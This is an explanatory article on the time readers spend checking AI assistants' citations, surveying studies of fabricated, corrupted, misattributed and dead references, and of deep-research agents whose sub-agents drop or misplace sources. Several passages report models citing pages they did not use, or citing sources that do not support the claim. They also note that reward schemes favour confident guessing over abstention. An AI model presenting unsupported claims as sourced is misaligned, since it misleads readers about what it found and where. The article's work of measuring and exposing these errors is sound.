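# The time cost of plausible but wrong citations from AI assistants

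## What a citation from an AI assistant can get wrong

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often attach references to their answers, which can be numbered links, bibliography entries or the names of court cases. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Many assistants are now search-augmented models, which search the web before or while they answer. Deep research agents run many searches and then write a long report with citations throughout.

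Readers use an AI assistant's citations to decide how far to trust its answer. Some citations point to works that do not exist, and others point to real works that do not contain what the assistant attributes to them. Both kinds look like correct citations, so a careful reader has to check every one. Evaluations of AI assistants rarely include the time this takes.

### Four kinds of failure

Readers normally assume that a cited source exists, that it matches the citation's description, and that it supports the sentence where it is cited. Each of these assumptions can be wrong on its own.

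A *fabricated citation* refers to a work, case or page that does not exist. In May 2025 the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which listed more than 500 sources. One entry named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on adolescent mental health in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Keyes had worked on the subject but had not written the paper, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. The journal issue contained no such article, and the link did not work. Officials blamed formatting for the report's citation problems, but experts consulted by PolitiFact saw signs typical of AI generation.

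A *corrupted citation* refers to a real work but gets details such as the authors or year wrong. *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (Dukanovic, 2025), filed in federal court, describes one. Dukanovic represented Anthropic, Claude's maker, in a copyright case brought by music publishers. Dukanovic had given Claude a link to a statistics article and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the correct link, journal and year, but the wrong title and authors.

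Opposing counsel understandably told the court that the article was imaginary (Fortune, 2025), since a search for the cited title would have found nothing, although the link would have led to the article. A citation is corrupted rather than fabricated if its correct details are enough to identify one real work. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates wrong details with no traceable source from those that belong to another real paper or to another version of the same one.

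A *misattributed citation* refers to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. The same government report cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. A statistician on the review told NOTUS that it had not looked at psychotherapy. Many misattributions are milder. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts misrepresentations of real papers into nine categories. Readers can spot some, like a changed percentage or a reversed finding, by comparing the claim with the source. Others take some understanding to spot, such as when a claim extends a finding about Twitter to all social media, or when a source supports the first half of a sentence but doesn't address the second.

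A *stale link* points to a page that once existed but is now gone, perhaps because an organization rebuilt its website. The assistant may simply have relied on an old search index. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes stale links from invented ones by looking up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive holds a copy from any date, the paper counts the link as stale. Otherwise, it treats the page as one that probably never existed. The archive has gaps, so this method will misclassify some real pages.

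Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for several of these failures, but researchers define it differently. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, use it for wrong details, untraceable references and misattribution. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, uses it only for references that contain verifiably fabricated information, not for those that are merely incomplete. By that definition, the lawyers' citation would count as hallucinated because its authors were invented, even though the article is real. A published rate of "hallucinated citations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted, and it is even harder to compare two such rates.

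### From memory or from a page

The errors to expect in a citation depend a good deal on whether the assistant produced it from memory or from pages it retrieved.

Memory here means what training has left in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The parameters don't contain a catalogue of papers. When a user asks for a source, the model writes the reference piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the last. For a famous paper that appeared many times in the training text, the likely continuation is usually the correct one. For a paper that is obscure, or plausible but nonexistent, the same process still produces a surname that fits the field, a journal that publishes such work and a volume number that fits the year. The finished text doesn't show which parts the model recalled and which it made up. Memory therefore leads mainly to fabricated and corrupted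 citations, but it can also produce misattributed ones, when the model gives a real title correctly and guesses at the findings.

In a system that uses retrieval, a search tool fetches pages, software places their text in the model's input, and the model writes an answer with markers that point back to them. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), distinguishes systems by the order of these steps. Some fetch sources before writing the answer. Others write the answer first and then search for a source for each claim, which is risky because the search is for something that agrees with a sentence already written.

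Software can write almost all of the reference instead of the model. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a system in which a developer supplies the documents and the software splits them into sentences or other chunks. The model marks the chunks it is citing in a fixed format, and the software converts those marks into a document number, a position and the quoted passage. Anthropic describes the results as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". For web searches, OpenAI gives developers a list of the cited addresses and page titles, and the places in the answer where each applies. With pointers like these, the cited source exists, but the assistant's sentence may still misrepresent what it says.

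Retrieval shifts the errors toward misattributed citations and stale links, but some fabrication remains because some systems still let the model write web addresses itself. Rao and colleagues suspect that deep research agents sometimes combine the addresses of several pages they have read into a plausible new one, but the researchers can't confirm this without access to the systems' internals.

A model can also have the right pages in its input and answer from memory anyway. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests for this by changing a fact, typically a date, everywhere it occurs in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. If the model now gives the altered date, it was using the passages; if it repeats the original date, it was using memory, whatever it cites. The paper distinguishes support (the page agrees with the claim) from provenance (the claim came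 from the page). Support matters more to a reader who only wants to know whether a sentence is true, and a page that backs the claim is useful even if the claim didn't come from it. Poor provenance is still a warning, because the citation may show only that the assistant found a page to go with its answer.

### The existence check and the support check

Checking a citation takes two steps. The *existence check* establishes whether the cited work exists and matches the details given. A reader opens the link, or searches for the title in a registry of scholarly publications such as Crossref, and compares the authors, year and journal. This catches fabricated citations, corrupted citations and dead links. The *support check* means reading the source to see whether it backs the claim, and only this catches a misattributed citation. *Checking time* is the number of minutes a person spends on both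 checks. The support check usually takes longer, since it can mean reading a long paper to verify one sentence.

Confirming that a citation's details are correct tells a reader little about whether the source supports the claim, and vice versa. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a program that checks scientific manuscripts, calls a match in Crossref necessary but insufficient, because the cited paper must also support the claim. The lawyers in the Anthropic case did the slower, harder check properly but missed errors in the details. By Dukanovic's account, they clicked the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported the expert's testimony and corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice that the title and authors were wrong.

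Neither check establishes whether the claim is true. A source can exist, match its description, say what the assistant reports, and still be wrong. *sciwrite-lint* tries to go further by also examining the cited papers' own references, but a person with a deadline will generally stop at the cited source.

### A report with 40 citations

Suppose an analyst at a charity asks a deep research agent for a report on lead in drinking water and gets one with 40 citations. Two are fabricated, ten are misattributed and 28 are sound. All 40 have authors, a title, a year and a link in the same format. The *base rate*, the share of citations that are bad before anyone checks, is 12 in 40, or 30%. These numbers are illustrative, and real error rates vary widely between systems and subjects.

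The analyst doesn't know how many citations are wrong, or which ones. To be sure of the report, the analyst must run 40 existence checks, which expose the two fabricated citations, and then 38 support checks on the real sources, which expose the ten misattributed ones. That makes 78 checks to find 12 errors. The 28 sound citations account for 56 of those checks, because the analyst can't tell them from the faulty ones without checking.

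Shortcuts save time but miss bad citations. An analyst who stops after the existence checks removes the two fabricated citations, which are the most embarrassing, but keeps all ten misattributed ones. Each of those becomes an *undetected error*, a bad citation that the reader accepts and uses. Checking a random sample of ten citations in full will find three bad ones on average, which is enough to show that the report is unreliable. But it doesn't show which of the other 30 are bad, and there is a 56% chance that the sample includes neither of the fabricated citations.

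### Why the cost stays out of sight

An ordinary accuracy score for this report would be 70%, since 28 of its 40 citations are sound. If a new version of the agent halved the errors, to one fabricated citation and five misattributed ones, the score would rise to 85%. Readers who skip the checking would be misled less often, but an analyst who wants to be sure would save no time. The analyst would still have to check that all 40 sources exist, and then check whether 39 of them support the claims they are cited for, one more than before, because one more source is real.

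The score also doesn't measure how easy each citation is to check. Two reports with the same 12 errors would get the same 70%, even if one linked every claim to the exact passage and the other linked to the front page of 300-page PDFs. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) criticizes benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, for typically reporting only accuracy or a final score. It proposes that they also report the resources needed for checking, including human time. The paper also borrows an idea from the economics of used cars, which applies to neat references because they are very easy to produce: when buyers can't inspect quality, easily produced signs of quality can displace the real thing.

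In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) similarly argues that the value of an AI workflow to a financial firm depends less on how often it is right than on how much of its output a person must still check. If a tool doesn't indicate how confident it is, the reviewer has no basis for checking only part of its output. The analyst with the 40 citations was in this position, and would have known where to start if the agent had reliably marked the references it was less sure of.

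What a score leaves out also matters because developers train models on scores. After a model has learned to predict text, it goes through *post-training*, which shapes how it answers people. In one common form, the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the *reward*, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can come from human ratings, a fixed rule such as whether a link opens, or a *judge model*, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Researchers also use judge models for evaluation. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, used simple matching rules to grade most bibliographic details and asked a judge model about the doubtful ones, specifically whether a value overlapped meaningfully with the true one and whether it clearly came from a different paper.

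If the reward ignores the reader's time, nothing in this process pushes the model to save it. The clearest case is *abstention*, which means saying that no source was found, or that the answer is not known, instead of guessing. If the agent had abstained on the two claims it had no source for, the analyst would not have had to search for papers that don't exist. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that under right-or-wrong grading, a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Rewarding abstention is also difficult, because a model that declines every question makes no mistakes but is useless. The practical challenge, according to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), is to make abstention selective.

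## How often assistants invent sources

In the charity's report, two of 40 citations (5%) were fabricated. Measured rates range from almost zero to 98%. The biggest difference is between models that cite from memory and models that pick from records in their input. In tests of GPT-5, about half of its references were untraceable when it cited from memory, and practically none were when it picked from records.

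### Citing from memory

Walters and Wilder (2023) set the usual baseline in *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the models behind ChatGPT, for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. According to Rao and colleagues' summary of the study, 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. Fabricated references were also more likely than real ones to include a link (18% against 5%).

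Much larger benchmarks followed in 2026. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Their software searched for every title, first in bibliographic databases and then on the open web, and accepted a reference if its title nearly matched that of a real work. Of the roughly 332,000 references that the software could read, half failed this check. A DeepSeek model had the lowest share of invalid references, at 14%, and Tencent's Hunyuan had the highest, at 95%. The share was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked 400 of the failures by hand and agreed with the software on 392.

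These rates are high partly because the prompt told the model that it "MUST provide exactly" the requested number of references and must not return an empty list. A model that could recall only six of ten papers had to invent the other four or disobey. Xu and colleagues therefore call their rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate of everyday use. Matching only titles lowers the rates, because a reference with the right title and invented authors passes the check.

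In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, to list at least eight papers and to include only those they were confident exist. The models produced 69,557 references across four academic fields. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the closest record in three scholarly databases. The title counted for 60% of the score, and the authors and year for 20% each. Any reference scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated. By this standard, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

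But more than half of these "hallucinated" references were probably real works with wrong details. Naser had a model with web search look up 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 existed. If references in that band count as real, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the combined rate for all ten models falls from 42% to 17%. Only 6% of the failed references resembled nothing in the databases. Readers still have to search for a work cited with wrong details, but they may find the real paper.

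None of Naser's 3,030 control answers contained a citation, but the control prompts told the models not to cite anything. The result mainly shows that the models followed that instruction. It doesn't establish Naser's further conclusion that models invent references only because people ask for them.

### Real references come back

Naser ran each prompt three times. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for references that it gave in two or more runs. The pattern was similar across models, where 16.5% of titles that only one model gave were real, compared with 87.4% of titles that two models gave.

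Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure. They ran the same request again and counted how many of a model's titles were repeats. For GPT-5, 51% of the titles in valid references were repeats, compared with 4% in invalid ones. This is consistent with a model writing references from memory, because the most likely title for a famous paper is the same on every run, while an invented title is one of many plausible continuations.

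A reader without database access could therefore ask the same question three times and keep the references that recur. This is a crude filter, since about one in nine of the recurring references still had no match and more than a quarter of the discarded ones were real. It also favors famous work, so a reader looking for one obscure study is likely to lose it. The real papers in Naser's sample had a median of roughly 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while 50 to 100 is typical for those fields.

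### Which details fail, and where in the network

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine openly available models write 108,000 computer science references from memory, in eight citation styles and in batches of 5, 10 or 15. They graded each part of a reference separately by comparing it with records in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly works. When the index was inconclusive, they checked again using a model with web search.

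The models made the most errors in author names. In batches of 15, no model got the authors right in more than 14% of references, while the best models got about 40% of titles right. No model got more than 8% of references completely right. Citation style didn't affect accuracy, but batch size did. One Qwen model's title accuracy fell from 55% in batches of five to 34% in batches of 15, and the first two references in a batch were the most reliable. The models seem to run out of papers they can cite accurately and then continue generating references.

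Chen and colleagues then looked for signs of these errors inside one model, Qwen2.5-32B. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Probes trained on one detail of a reference, such as its authors, scored between 0.81 and 0.92 at separating correct from incorrect details, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same probes scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on a different detail, close to guessing. This suggests that the model has no single internal signal for an invented reference. If it had one, a probe trained on titles should also have worked on authors.

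The researchers next identified the individual neurons, the network's smallest computing units, that carried these signals. From about 1.8 million, they selected 30 to 224 for each detail, keeping only those that a statistical procedure picked repeatedly on different samples of the data. They then changed the neurons' activity while the model wrote new references. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four cut title accuracy from 76% to 5%, while switching them off raised it to 83%. Switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%.

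I would read the two directions differently, and the paper's own numbers show why.

Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero, which looks more like general damage than an effect specific to titles. The gains from switching neurons off are small. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so six percentage points is about six references. Switching off the venue neurons made venue accuracy worse. Although the experiment is far from a fix, it supports the idea that particular neurons contribute to these errors, at least in one model and one subject.

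### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the variation comes from the topic and date of the papers. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, on average 29% of references were invalid for research on computing and language, and 80% for digital libraries. Date mattered even more, with 28% of references dated 2000 invalid, against 99% of those dated 2025. Naser's models did best on AI research (27%) and worst on structural engineering (50%), and all ten did worse when the prompt asked for recent papers instead of foundational ones. Naser also cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less-studied disorders. In each case, the models did worse where their training data probably contained less text about the papers.

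In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) found that models cited better in the arts and humanities than in four scientific fields. This may not hold across the humanities, because their humanities topics came from an encyclopedia of philosophy, and standard philosophical topics have a well-known literature.

The rate also depends on the model, but newer models aren't reliably better. In Naser's audit, it fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for its successor GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5. The looser matching rule doesn't reverse either change. Comparing models across studies is riskier. GPT-5 had 51% invalid references in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, while the smaller GPT-5-mini had 11% in Naser's audit, even though the larger model did better in both of the same-generation pairs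 Naser tested. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different subjects, instructions and scoring.

The scoring method alone can reverse a result. Author names were the least accurate citation detail in the study by Chen and colleagues, but they tied for most accurate in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, at 91% correct. Rao and Callison-Burch supplied the paper's title and first author in their prompts and checked only the first author's surname. When they required every surname to match, accuracy fell to 80%.

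### When the assistant can search the web

Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search switched on. For each of 931 real papers, they asked for a reference in BibTeX, a format that reference-management software reads. The models were told which paper to cite, so the test measured only whether they could describe it correctly. Of the details they gave or should have given, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% were fabricated. But each reference had nine details, and only 50.9% of the references were correct in all nine.

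The models ran a search for 97% of the papers, but they still got only 65% of details right on papers from 2025 and 2026, compared with 93% on famous papers. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that models rely on memory even when they can search. Slow indexing by search engines probably contributes too. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers dropped from 60% for 2025 to 35% for 2026, although both years are after its knowledge cutoff, and the researchers attribute that drop to indexing delays. Gemini's accuracy on recent papers was 83%, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude.

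Web addresses are a separate problem, and Rao and colleagues measured them in three steps:

1. Software extracted the web addresses from reports that ten systems had written in response to 100 research questions.
2. It requested each address, as a browser would. An error or a failed connection counted as a dead link. The researchers made an exception for the "forbidden" error, which sites often send to automated visitors. When they later opened a sample of such pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites.
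3. It used the Wayback Machine to separate stale links from those that probably never existed, which the paper calls hallucinated.

The share of hallucinated links ran from 3.0% to 13.3%. These six systems show the range:

| System | Links tested | Dead | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
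| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

A system that takes its links from a search index will sometimes return a stale link, one to a page that has since disappeared. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had no stale links, which suggests that their dead links didn't come from search results, though Rao and colleagues couldn't look inside the systems to confirm this.

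Across the two deep research agents, 10.7% of links were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% across the eight search-augmented models. The gap comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links and had by far the highest rate, so it doesn't show that deep research agents in general invent more. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than six of the eight search-augmented models. The difference between the two agents may come from whether the software restricts a report to pages the agent opened.

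### What a missing archive copy can prove

The archive has gaps, so a missing copy doesn't prove that a page never existed. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, mainly because they left out ambiguous links, some of which are dead. But they also acknowledge that gaps in the archive push the hallucinated count up, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar test to conversational assistants and describes links without an archived copy as only likely to be hallucinated.

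The test also can't detect a working link that opens the wrong page.

The same paper has a second, larger dataset of 168,021 links from newer models, but it is less useful for measuring invention because the researchers took the links from the search tools' results instead of from the text of the answers. A dead link there shows that a search tool returned a dead page, and the model may never have written the address. The dead-link rates were 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

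### More citations, more bad ones

A long list of references wasn't a sign of care in these data. Gemini's deep research agent gave the most links, about 113 per question, and had the highest hallucination rate, 13.3%. That is about 15 links per report that probably never worked. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 links per question, of which one or two were hallucinated. In the second dataset, GPT-5.1 gave more than four times as many links per question as Gemini 2.5 Pro and had twice the rate of dead links.

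Rao and colleagues suggest that a system collecting many sources starts to include marginal ones. That is plausible, but they compared a few different systems, so the effect of the number of citations can't be separated from the systems' other differences. Chen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it kept the model the same, and accuracy fell as the number of references increased. It only covers citing from memory, though, and Xu and colleagues saw no consistent effect between 10 and 30 references. Perhaps most of the drop in accuracy happens before the tenth. Each extra citation still adds to the reader's checking time, and there is no evidence here that it makes the others more reliable.

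### Models from 2026

More recent models are still unreliable when citing from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Most responses overall contained a fabricated reference, compared with 35.3% of responses from the five models first released in 2026. Only 31.8% of those five models' responses were correct in every detail. The 35.3% figure doesn't show that models have got worse since 2023, when GPT-4's figure was 18%, because the tasks and scoring were different.

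Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, partly because it answered only about half the time. Roughly a fifth of the references it did give were fabricated, which is still better for a reader than a model that always answers. Only one other model ever declined to answer.

Letting a model reason longer before it answers may also help. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 gave more verifiable references at higher reasoning effort settings.

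The largest improvement comes from giving the model real records to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models picked about ten references each from a supplied set, and the researchers counted every citation that matched none of the records. The initial rate of such citations was at most 1.2% for any model, 0.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.00% for GPT-5. Fabrication is therefore already rare when models choose from supplied records, but the chosen source may still not support the sentence. None of these studies covers the models released in November 2026, so the rates for citing from memory may have fallen since.

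## Real sources that do not support the claim

Once an assistant can search, most of its bad citations point to real sources. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had AI agents research unsolved biomedical questions and checked the 4,863 citations in their answers. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that didn't support the claim, according to a judge model. The figure was 10.6% with a second judge model from a different family.

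In one of these answers, an agent reported that an mRNA vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial. The citation would have passed an existence check, but its identifier belonged to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

### How a claim loses its source

Other misattributions build up over several steps. Deep research agents often split the work between sub-agents, which are separate runs of a language model with their own instructions. A searcher fetches and summarizes pages, a researcher combines the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator merges the notes into the final report and decides which references to keep. Because the orchestrator mostly works from the notes rather than the original pages, a mistake in the notes looks the same as a sourced fact.

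Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such mistakes through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They started with sentences in the final report that the cited sources didn't support. A judge model compared each sentence with the material its writer had received. If the sentence matched that material and kept its citations, the judge moved back a step and repeated the test on the notes, until it found where the error had entered.

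Three of the errors they traced in AI-Q show different routes:

- The search tool summarized news articles about a new US Space Force office and added plans to share tracking data through joint databases. None of the articles mentioned such plans. The researcher repeated them with links to the articles, and the orchestrator faithfully summarized the researcher.
- A researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, complete with commands, and cited Google's official documentation. The orchestrator shortened this to a vaguer statement, which is harder to recognize as false, and kept the citation.
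- A researcher took figures on pension funds' infrastructure holdings from several documents but cited only an OECD survey, which doesn't support them. The figures may be correct, but a reader who opens the survey won't find them.

Sub-agents that condensed a single page made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sampled sentences from the searcher's single-page summaries had an error, compared with 46.6% of those from the researcher, which combined several pages. Merging sources seems to cause errors in itself, since the researcher ran on GPT-5 mini, a larger model than the searcher's GPT-5 nano. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that weaker models explain much of the difference between sub-agents, but a weaker model can't explain this gap.

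The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were statements that the sub-agent's input didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, and the largest group, at 48%, was sentences where the orchestrator had dropped the citation. Those sentences leave the reader with no source to check, but they aren't misattributed. The results come from 20 research questions, and the judge model agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

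A single model can also cite a source it did not use. *Cited but Unused* showed that a model may answer from memory while citing a page in its input. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a model that answers from retrieved passages. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), they found that a model can cite a passage for a statement it did not take from that passage.

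### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually measure support with two ratios:

- **Citation recall** = claims that their cited sources fully support ÷ all claims that need a citation
- **Citation precision** = citations that support the claim they are attached to ÷ all citations

In the charity's report on lead in drinking water, 28 of 40 citations were sound, so its precision is 70%. If the report makes 50 claims that need a source, and 40 have one citation each while ten have none, its recall is 28 in 50, or 56%. An agent could raise its precision by citing only the easiest claims, but its recall would then be low. It could also attach five sources to every sentence in case one fits, which would raise recall and lower precision. Some versions of precision count a citation that supports only part of a claim, and others do not.

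When Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q on 50 questions, its precision was 87.6% and its recall was 64.5%. Most of its citations were useful, but more than a third of the claims that needed support weren't fully supported. The team then tried instructing the orchestrator not to use information without a citation and, separately, giving it extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes. Each change raised recall by about five percentage points, but the standard errors were three to four points, so chance could account for much of the gain. Precision rose to 91.0% with the instruction and 94.1% with the extracts.

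Some papers use "precision" and "recall" to mean something else. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, compares the set C of papers an agent cited with the "gold" set G of papers an expert author cited on the same question. Precision is |C ∩ G| / |C|, the share of cited papers that are in the gold set, and recall is |C ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the gold set that the agent cited. An agent could score perfectly on both by citing exactly the papers in the gold set, but for the wrong claims, so Chaganti measures support separately. The distinction also matters to developers who use precision and recall as a training reward.

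### Fourteen models and three tests

The broadest comparison of deep research citations comes from the consultancy PwC. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models web search and asked them to write cited reports on 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. Software split each report into sentences, matched the sentences with their citations and fetched the cited pages. Each citation then faced three tests:

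1. *Link Works* asks whether the address returns an accessible page.
2. *Relevant Content* asks a judge model whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence.
3. *Fact Check* asks a judge model whether the page supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
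| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
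| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed Fact Check. The three open-source models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

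GPT-5.4's results show most clearly why opening a link is not enough to check a citation. Nearly all the model's links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but fewer than half of the citations passed Fact Check.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between the columns. Fact Check gives a citation zero if the page contradicts the sentence, if the page doesn't contain the facts, or if the judge is uncertain. A sentence with a failed citation may therefore be true, and the page may even support it. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. Writers often intend this, but sometimes they mean to cite the source only for the last sentence.

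Fact Check also compares a sentence with only one cited page at a time. If a sentence takes one fact from each of two pages and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations can fail even though a human reader would accept them. All of these choices tend to lower the scores.

The judge for Relevant Content receives only the first 5,000 characters of a page. The paper describes no such limit for Fact Check, so truncation is a smaller worry there. The researchers don't name the judge model. They adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they report no rate of agreement with people.

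The number of questions is also unclear. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a cited report for 83.3% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 96.7%. Neither percentage matches a whole number of questions out of 130, but they match 25 and 29 out of 30. Some of the results may therefore come from fewer than the 130 questions the paper states.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit et al., 2026) audited a different set of search and deep research systems and found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%. That is close to the PwC range, so the low figures are less likely to result from one team's scoring.

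### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is one use of an outside tool, such as a web search. The share of citations that passed Fact Check fell for both:

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
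| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. The average fall was about 42 percentage points (the paper gives it as 42%), with GPT-5.4 falling 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 falling 22. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between two and ten calls, changed much less up to 100, and then dropped again at 150. Claude had nearly levelled off by 50 calls.

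The starting percentages are uncertain because the tables don't give the number of citations behind each one, and with two tool calls there may have been very few. The 78.6% could be 11 out of 14 and the 80.0% could be four out of five, although larger samples could give the same percentages. GPT-5.4's later fall from 46% to 17% is harder to dismiss, because the percentages in those rows are only possible with samples of roughly 100 citations or more.

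Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. They say a model given more passages is more likely to mix up which passage each fact came from. This fits the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced to merging. The scoring may also contribute, because an agent that has read more pages can combine more of them in one sentence, and Fact Check penalizes such sentences.

Reading more of each source had the opposite effect in Chaganti's experiment, which kept one small model fixed and varied how much of each paper it saw. The cited papers supported 45% of the model's claims when it saw 400 characters per paper, and 58% when it saw 1,500. Giving the model the gold papers did not change the 58% figure, so the improvement came from reading more of each cited paper. An automatic grader produced these scores, and the gain may not continue for long documents, since 1,500 characters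 is less than a page. But the two experiments together suggest that an agent with limited capacity should read fewer sources more fully.

### Law, medicine and Wikipedia

Specialist legal tools had this problem early. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to GPT-4 and to research tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Westlaw, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a proposition. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. These results are for 2024 products, and they don't give a misattribution rate because the definition also covers errors of law. The definition is still useful because it counts an answer as hallucinated if it misstates what a case held, even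 when the case is real.

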